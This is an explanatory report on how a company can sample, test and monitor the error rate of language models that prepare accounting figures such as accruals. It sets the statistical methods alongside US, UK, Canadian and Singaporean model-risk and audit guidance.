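A sample supports a conclusion about the figures the company drew it from. Applying that conclusion to next month's figures assumes that they will resemble the ones tested. Statisticians call the formal version of this assumption exchangeability, which means that shuffling the tested and future cases together would make no statistical difference. A new version of the model breaks this assumption, and a reworded prompt, a lower spending limit or a change in a supplier's billing can also break it.

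Retesting takes less work if the company keeps its old samples and their correct answers. It can run the new model on the same 482 cases, and a program can compare the results in minutes. If the old model got one figure wrong and the new one gets nine wrong, the company should not switch.

A good result on old cases is weaker evidence, because staff may have adjusted the prompt until those cases came out right. The company also needs fresh cases, including any new type of document. If only the leases have changed, it can limit the new sample to leases. A change of model affects everything, so the company needs a full-size sample again.

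Auditors who test before year-end have a similar problem with the remaining months of the year. GAO tells them to do further work on that period and to look for evidence when managers say nothing has changed. The example company could test its model in September and draw smaller samples in each of the last three months. It would also need a record, from the supplier or its own software, of which version of the model produced each figure.

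### When another model checks the sample

Checking 482 figures by hand takes about 240 hours, so a company may want a second model to do it. The PCAOB distinguishes sampling risk from nonsampling risk, which includes the chance that auditors examine an incorrect item and fail to recognise the error. A larger sample reduces only sampling risk, so an auditor can examine every item and still miss a material misstatement.

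The effect is easy to calculate. If the checker recognises a share s of the errors it sees, the chance that one check reveals an error is s × p instead of p, and the formula becomes:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s × p)

A checker that recognises half of the errors needs to check 598 figures instead of 299 to test a 1% limit. If it checks only 299 and finds no errors, the result supports a limit of about 2%. A person who recalculates each figure and catches 90% of errors would need to check 332.

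This correction works only if the company knows s. Two models often make the same mistake, so the second may detect few of the errors that matter most. If it misses every error of a certain kind, a larger sample will not help. A person should check at least part of the sample against source documents, including figures where the two models match. The second model can still save time by finding the right contract or invoice for the person to read.

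### Why auditors can test a program once

Auditors don't usually need to sample an ordinary program's calculations. An accounting system that multiplies balances by an interest rate applies the same instructions to every loan, so testing one loan of each type shows how it treats the rest. The PCAOB's internal control standard, *AS 2201*, also allows benchmarking, which means relying on an earlier year's test of an automated control instead of repeating it. The control must not have changed, and the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations must still work.

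The PCAOB reasons that entirely automated controls generally don't break down through human failure. Benchmarking suits a control that the auditor can match to a defined program, that seldom changes, and that has reliable records of when it last changed. The auditor must also consider the data the program uses, because a correct interest calculation gives wrong results if someone alters the table of rates. The auditor has to test again after some time, partly because conditions may have changed, as when a program written for positive amounts begins to receive credits.

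The benchmarking provisions don't mention AI. A company could argue that its model qualifies if the version is fixed and the settings make the same input give the same output. The model would then be as stable as any other program, and the company could prove that nobody had changed it.

Testing a program once works because it follows the same rule for similar inputs. But a language model that reads one supplier's invoice correctly may misread the next because the due date is in a different place, even if it would repeat that mistake every time it read the same invoice. Many models also give different results when run again on the same files. A model that gets 20% of its figures wrong has an 80% chance of passing a single test and a 17% chance of passing eight in a row.

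Auditors should therefore not use benchmarking for any model whose output varies, or for most models whose output doesn't. The case for benchmarking is even weaker when the supplier of an online service can replace the model without the customer's involvement. Auditors should instead treat the model more like a person who performs the same task thousands of times, and sample its work.

A formula that the model wrote can qualify. Once a person has read and tested the formula for the interest accrual, and the company has locked it, it is an ordinary program even though a model wrote it. If the model writes a new formula every month, each one needs its own test. The automatic checks that recalculate totals can qualify too. A company can sample less by saving and reusing tested formulas wherever possible.

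### Guaranteed error rates from recent research

Statistical methods can limit the error rate of a model's output by accepting only some of its answers. The model or another program gives each answer a confidence score. The company uses past cases with known answers to find a threshold score above which the error rate is within the limit. It then accepts the answers above the threshold and sends the others to a person.

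*IntroConformal* (2026) applies one of these methods to statements that models make about images. For each possible threshold, it calculates an upper confidence limit on the share of false statements, then chooses the least strict threshold that meets the target. Trying many thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck, so the method corrects for this. With a target of 10% and a 10% risk of error, the corrected limit on false statements was 17%, about 27 times the example company's limit of 0.62%.

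The method also needs a lot of data to reach a low limit. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1 but takes no advantage of errors being rare. If the company found no errors and tried only one threshold, it would need

n = ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 0.0062²)

or about 39,000 cases, to support a limit of 0.62% at 95% confidence. The attribute formula needs 482. For figures that are simply right or wrong, the older method is far more efficient.

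*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) deals with the error rate among accepted answers, which is closer to what a finance department wants to know. It describes an earlier method, COIN, that also sets the threshold by an upper confidence limit. The standard theorem for controlling risk doesn't apply directly to this error rate, because it requires the risk to move in one direction as the threshold changes. A stricter threshold can remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, which raises the error rate among the rest. The paper's own method has an asymptotic guarantee, which becomes reliable as the number of test cases grows, so it offers less assurance for a small sample.

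These methods usually guarantee an average over all cases. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact guarantees for each kind of case are generally impossible with a limited sample. The accepted figures could therefore include the leases with a 10% error rate even when the overall guarantee holds. The guarantees also require new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, so a new model or type of contract requires new calibration.

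Accepting only high-scoring figures is still useful. The company can choose a score threshold using one set of past figures, then draw an ordinary attribute sample from the figures in a second set that score above it. It doesn't need to correct for the thresholds it tried on the first set, because it tests only one on the second. If a sample of 482 figures contains no errors, the company can apply the 0.62% limit to figures that score above the threshold, and a person has to check the rest.

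### Sampling compared with recalculating everything

Sampling is for checks that take a person's time, such as whether the model used the right contract, account or period. The company doesn't need to sample anything that a program can recalculate in full.

At 30 minutes per figure, checking a sample of 411 takes about 206 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for all 2,000. The saving grows with the number of figures. A company with 100,000 figures would need a sample of only about 480 for the same limit. At a limit of 0.1%, however, the example company would have to check 1,553 of its 2,000 figures, so it might as well check them all.

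Sampling helps estimate the number of errors, but only those in the sample can be found and corrected. If 12 figures are wrong, a sample of 411 will contain two or three of them on average, and the rest will stay in the accounts. If recalculating every figure catches 90% of errors, it would remove nearly 11 of the 12. The FRC suggests examining every item, or using a large sample, when the auditor expects a lot of misstatement. The same applies to a model that has just failed its test, because a second sample would mostly confirm that it still makes mistakes.

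Most companies will need to check some figures individually and sample the rest. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, such as one that could be wrong by more than the tolerable misstatement. The example company already has a second person recalculate its 60 largest or riskiest figures, which total $75m. That leaves $75m to sample, so an interval of $500,000 gives 150 selections and about 75 hours of work. The company should use a slightly smaller interval to allow for any errors the second person missed in the 60 figures.

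## What bank and audit regulators expect

Bank supervisors, audit regulators and professional bodies have published guidance that bears on language models in finance, but none of them sets an error rate that a company may accept. The example company therefore calculated its own limits, which are 0.62% of figures wrong after review and $900,000 of undetected error.

Bank supervisors give the most detailed advice on how to choose a limit, because banks have long used quantitative models to price loans and forecast losses. Banks use the term "model risk management" for testing, approving and monitoring these models. The example company isn't a bank and doesn't have to follow this advice, but much of it would work in its accounting department.

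### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, shaped how American banks managed their models for 15 years. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be qualitative or based on expert judgement, as long as the output was a number. The guidance listed financial reporting and public disclosures among the possible uses of models.

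A language model that reads contracts and returns an accrual could arguably meet this definition, but one that drafts the note explaining the accrual could not, because its output is text. The agencies left qualitative tools outside the guidance but still wanted banks to apply a rigorous control process to them.

SR 11-7 centered on validation. Suppose a bank's model forecasts that customers will fail to repay 2% of its loans. Validators assess the model's design and the data behind it, which the agencies called conceptual soundness. Through ongoing monitoring, they look for changes that could make the model unsuitable, such as a new type of borrower. In outcomes analysis, they compare the 2% forecast with the share of loans that customers actually fail to repay. The agencies expected banks to review every model at least once a year, and to adjust or rebuild a model if its results were consistently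 outside the bank's "predetermined thresholds of acceptability". The bank decided, before it saw the results, whether 2.2% or 3% would be outside the threshold.

The agencies also asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. They wrote that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. If a controller bought the software, an accountant who reports to that controller may see its faults but have too little influence to stop its use. A consultant from the supplier is competent to find faults but has little incentive to look for them.

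Banks could allow for a model's uncertainty by adjusting its output conservatively. However, the Federal Reserve noted that any such adjustment in public financial statements has to comply with accounting rules. The example company therefore can't add $900,000 of expense to its accounts as a cushion against errors it hasn't found, and has to prevent or find the errors instead.

### What SR 26-2 leaves out

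The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30bn in total assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models or do business that community banks traditionally don't. The agencies no longer expect banks to review every model annually, and let the frequency of review depend on the model.

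SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

SR 26-2 narrows the definition of a model to complex quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and deterministic software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. In a footnote, the agencies also exclude generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI, such as a program that scores loan applications, remain in scope. The agencies add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls for any tool that the guidance doesn't cover.

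These exclusions remove almost all the work that an accounting department would give a language model. Suppose a bank uses one to accrue 45 days of interest on a loan.

| Step | Status under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the rate and day count in the contract | Excluded as generative AI |
| A formula multiplies the principal by the rate and the days | Excluded as simple arithmetic |
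| A program recalculates the total | Excluded as deterministic software |

SR 26-2 covers estimates better than it covers figures with one right answer. A bank could accrue ten times too much interest without any step coming under the guidance, even though the agencies name errors in financial statements as a possible consequence of model risk. The same bank's credit loss allowance would be in scope if a statistical model produced it.

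### What an accounting department can borrow

Nothing stops a company from applying the principles of SR 26-2 to a tool that the agencies excluded.

The agencies base a model's materiality on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much depends on the output, which a bank might measure by the size of a loan portfolio. As for purpose, a model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements is generally considered riskier. In the example company, a model that prepares $30m of supplier accruals has high exposure. A model that only checks whether current assets are 1.5 times current liabilities produces a single ratio, but its purpose is to show whether the company has broken its loan agreement. Both models need rigorous testing. If a model has low exposure and its purpose carries little risk, the agencies accept that a bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch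 for changes that would make it material.

Banks still set their own performance thresholds. The agencies say a model may need to be adjusted or rebuilt if it makes material errors or if its performance persistently falls outside those thresholds. A company needs to treat these two cases differently, because it has to act the same day if a reviewer finds a $2m error, whereas a few small errors may be chance.

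Suppose the example company has someone recalculate 100 randomly chosen figures every month after review. If the true error rate is exactly 0.62%, the checks will find at least one error in 46% of months, so a single error isn't evidence that the model has breached its limit. Over a year, the company would expect about seven errors in 1,200 checks. Thirteen or more would be a persistent deviation, because the chance of that many is only about 4%. A lower count would not prove that the model meets the limit, which is harder to show.

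Outcomes analysis takes little effort for accruals, because the supplier's bill usually arrives within a few weeks. A program can compare every accrual with the later invoice and list the differences. It should start from the invoices, so that it also finds bills for which the model accrued nothing. A person then has to separate errors from reasonable estimates that turned out to be wrong.

The agencies also ask banks to consider the combined risk of their models, including any assumptions, data or methods that several models share. A company can easily overlook these shared parts when it uses language models. If the example company uses one supplier's model to prepare accruals, reconcile accounts and check the results, it may treat these as three tools with separate error rates. A single update from the supplier could raise all three error rates in the same month, and the checking tool might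 then accept the new mistakes.

The agencies expect banks to validate a supplier's product, understand its design as far as they can, and keep checking its results, even if the supplier refuses to reveal its code, data or methods. They accept that comparing a model with other models may be more practical than examining its theory. Such comparisons are a poor check on language models, which often make the same mistakes as one another, so the company should compare the model's figures with source documents instead.

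Banks often customise a vendor's model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the attachment to SR 26-2, explains in its closing passage that the agencies expect banks to document, justify and evaluate these adjustments. For a language model, the adjustments are mostly the company's own prompts, example documents and connections to other software. A company that changes the wording of its accrual prompt has customised the model again and should test the change.

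Validation generally comes before first use, but the agencies allow exceptions, such as an urgent business need. The bank should then tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. Suppose the example company's supplier withdraws the tested version of its model three days before the month-end close. Until the company finishes the full test of the new version, it could use that version only for supplier bills below $100,000, have people prepare everything else, and double the monthly sample. It should also cap the combined amount the untested version may handle, because a limit on each bill doesn't limit the total.

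The agencies warn that even an accurate model can be risky when a bank uses it for something it wasn't designed for. A model that has passed tests on supplier invoices needs a new test before the bank uses it on leases.

### The dispute over the exclusion

Commentators disagree about why the agencies left generative AI out and whether it matters. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology is changing too quickly for any fixed framework, but that banks still have to govern it. It also argues that the agencies wrote SR 11-7 to protect banks from bad models, whereas in SR 26-2 they also recognise the risk of not using models.

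American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* takes the opposing view that the agencies have left bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves, especially with agents. It cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left large gaps in cover. The percentage is less striking than it looks, because there can't have been many such lawsuits in 2021.

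In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a bank trade group, told the White House's science and technology office that the existing principles for model risk should apply to banks' use of AI. It wanted regulators to clarify how the principles apply, and preferred small improvements over a regulatory overhaul (CBA, 2025).

The speed of change is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but a weaker one for excluding language models from SR 26-2, which contains no such rules. Advice to set performance thresholds, compare outputs with outcomes and limit the use of untested models would hardly have become outdated within a year. But SR 11-7 stayed in place for 15 years, so the agencies had some reason to fear that anything they wrote about language models in 2026 would remain in force after it stopped being useful. Some of the older methods also fit language models poorly. For example,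 a validator can examine the equations and variables of a credit model but can't do the same for a language model that belongs to a supplier.

A bank is responsible for its accounts with or without SR 11-7. Without it, however, a bank that tolerates errors in 3% of figures and a bank that tolerates errors in 0.3% can both claim to follow sound practice, and an examiner has no agreed text for comparing them, although SR 11-7 would not have specified which rate was right.

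State officials have been less willing to wait than federal agencies. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use. Later that month, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. They want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

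### The planned request for information and the OCC's framework

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". The request would cover model risk management, and in particular banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Agencies use such requests to gather opinions before they decide whether to act, and the requests do not create rules.

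The law firm Goodwin expected formal guidance to follow an OCC report, which it quoted in *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) as saying that banks may consider using generative and agentic AI more widely "for material financial decisions". The OCC also acknowledged problems with validation, for which the industry is still developing methods. In June, The Daily Record (2026) still described the agencies' request for information as planned, and there was no sign of it by early December. Its questions are therefore unknown, including whether the agencies will ask banks what error rates they accept.

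The OCC was the first agency to act on its own, issuing a framework for its examiners on 4 November (OCC, 2026). The framework deals mainly with generative and agentic AI. It uses the term "super intelligence", from a recent executive order, for what agencies used to call artificial intelligence, so the term does not indicate how capable a model is. The OCC disclosed that it had used the technology to help prepare the document, and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the content.

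The OCC tells examiners to base their scrutiny on the consequences of a failure, how independently the system acts, and the degree of human oversight, rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, it says a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Similarly, in accounting, a small model that posts entries straight to the ledger may need a tighter error tolerance than a stronger model whose schedules an accountant reviews.

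*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that under the framework, banks may set metrics and thresholds according to a system's potential consequences, its independence, and how much its results vary. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. This supports separate limits for the frequency and size of errors.

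The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The example company's independent recalculation of its 60 largest or riskiest figures is the first kind of control. Its sampling of 1,700 smaller figures is closer to the second, since no one approves most of them individually. Morrison Foerster lists operating volume and reversibility among the factors that may determine which kind a bank chooses. An accrual that the company can correct next month may need less approval in advance than a figure in a published annual report.

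The OCC now considers some principles of model risk management instructive for the models that SR 26-2 excludes. Banks may adjust how often and how independently they validate models that give varying answers or that a supplier keeps updating. This only partly answers the complaint about a gap. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework and that it contains no enforceable standards. Banks will probably read it closely anyway, because it describes what an examiner may ask about.

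### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Supervisors in Britain, Canada and Singapore include language models in their guidance. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its model risk management principles, SS1/23, in May 2023. They apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) completed Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline will apply to insurers as well as banks. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies.

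| Guidance | Takes effect | Language models | Who chooses the error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, SR 26-2 | April 2026 | Excluded | The bank |
| United Kingdom, SS1/23 | May 2024 | Covered if they meet the definition of a model, which allows text as output | The bank |
| Canada, E-23 | May 2027 | Covered, because the definition includes AI methods | The institution |
| Singapore, MAS guidelines | October 2027, with some parts in October 2028 | Covered | The institution, in proportion to its risks |

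The PRA's definition of a model resembles the one in SR 11-7, but it covers qualitative as well as quantitative output. A language model that reads a lease and writes an explanation of the accounting treatment can therefore count as a model under the PRA's definition. The Federal Reserve's old definition would have excluded it, and the new one excludes all generative AI. An international bank that uses the same language model in both countries has to decide whether to run two sets of controls. Many will probably find it simpler to apply the British principles everywhere, which would narrow the gap in American coverage without any action by American regulators.

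The PRA expects banks to monitor models against thresholds for acceptable performance, and OSFI expects institutions to define monitoring criteria and respond when a model breaches them, but neither regulator specifies the values. The PRA also expects a bank to report to its audit committee at least once a year on how well it manages the risk of models used in financial reporting, partly so that the external auditor can use the report in planning. The example company could easily do the same with a two-page report giving the measured error rate, the largest error found and any changes of model. This would be more useful to its auditor than a statement that staff review all AI output.

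The AI risk management guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) take effect in phases. Requirements on oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and controls over the life cycle of an AI system start on 7 October 2028 (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). The later date matters more for a tolerance, because the life cycle controls cover testing and monitoring. Institutions remain accountable for AI that other companies develop or operate for them (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). MAS may issue further guidance on agents, and will consult the industry in 2027 on what would be useful (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026).

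The wider scope of these regimes hasn't produced a common error rate. MAS lets each firm tailor its approach to its risks, so two banks in Singapore could accept different rates and both comply. Unlike in the United States, a supervisor in London can use published principles to ask a bank to show its thresholds for a language model, and supervisors in Ottawa and Singapore will soon be able to do the same.

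### Guidance for preparers and auditors

COSO's guidance on generative AI is more relevant to the example company than anything from a bank supervisor. If the company's shares trade in the United States, SEC rules require its managers to assess internal control against a recognised framework, and most companies use COSO's. COSO leaves each company to define its own acceptable error levels.

An accuracy limit alone would not have caught the missing accrual in COSO's quarterly billing case, because a test of recorded accruals would have found no errors. A company that follows COSO's advice should therefore also set a limit for completeness.

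The American Institute of CPAs issued guidance for auditors in October 2026. What auditors learn about a client's reliance on AI affects how much they test, so a company that has kept its own test results can save itself and its auditors some work.

Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has concentrated on the tools that auditors use. In June 2025, it published guidance on AI in audits, which includes an example of a tool that picks out unusual journal entries and advice on what to document. It also reviewed how the six largest British audit firms approve automated tools, and found that they did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. Such a firm would find it awkward to criticise a client for not measuring its model's error rate. The FRC's later guidance on generative and agentic AI also covers their use in audits, so a company preparing its accounts can learn from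 it but can't treat it as a standard for its own figures.

In the United States, the PCAOB amended its audit evidence standards in 2024 to address technology-assisted analysis, such as using a program to search every sales entry for unusual amounts. The amendments apply to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors must evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a client received from outside and passed on to them. The PCAOB also set out what auditors should consider when investigating items a program selects. The amendments don't specify how accurate the program must be.

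The PCAOB's staff also asked audit firms and companies how they were using generative AI, and reported the answers in July 2024. Most firms were then using it for administrative work and research. The firms told the staff that the person who used the tool remained responsible for the result, and that supervisors should review the work at least as carefully as work done without AI. That is a sensible minimum, but it assumes that ordinary review is good enough. In experiments, reviewers missed roughly 30% to 60% of errors, whether or not they thought a machine had made them.

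The PCAOB's suggested tolerable rate of 5% or less for failures to carry out a control is the closest this guidance comes to a numerical error tolerance, but it would be far too loose for wrong figures. At 5%, the example company would accept 100 wrong figures out of 2,000. If each were wrong by $50,000 in the same direction, the total error would be $5m, two and a half times the company's overall materiality.

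### Why regulators leave the number to companies

A single permitted error rate would suit few companies. If 1% of 2,000 figures are wrong by $50,000 each, the errors total $1m, which is half of the example company's overall materiality but only 1% of the materiality of a company whose threshold is $100m. If a regulator set the rate low enough to protect readers of the first company's accounts, the second company would have to do a lot of unnecessary checking.

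The disadvantage is that managers who choose their own limit can choose a generous one, or choose it after seeing the test results. Suppose the example company tests its model, finds that 1.1% of figures are wrong after review, and only then adopts a limit of 1.2%. The model passes, but the test is no evidence that 1.2% is acceptable. The word "predetermined" in the 2011 guidance partly addressed this problem. A company can make this kind of adjustment much harder to hide from its auditor by recording and dating the limit before testing, and by having someone who doesn't benefit from using the model approve it.
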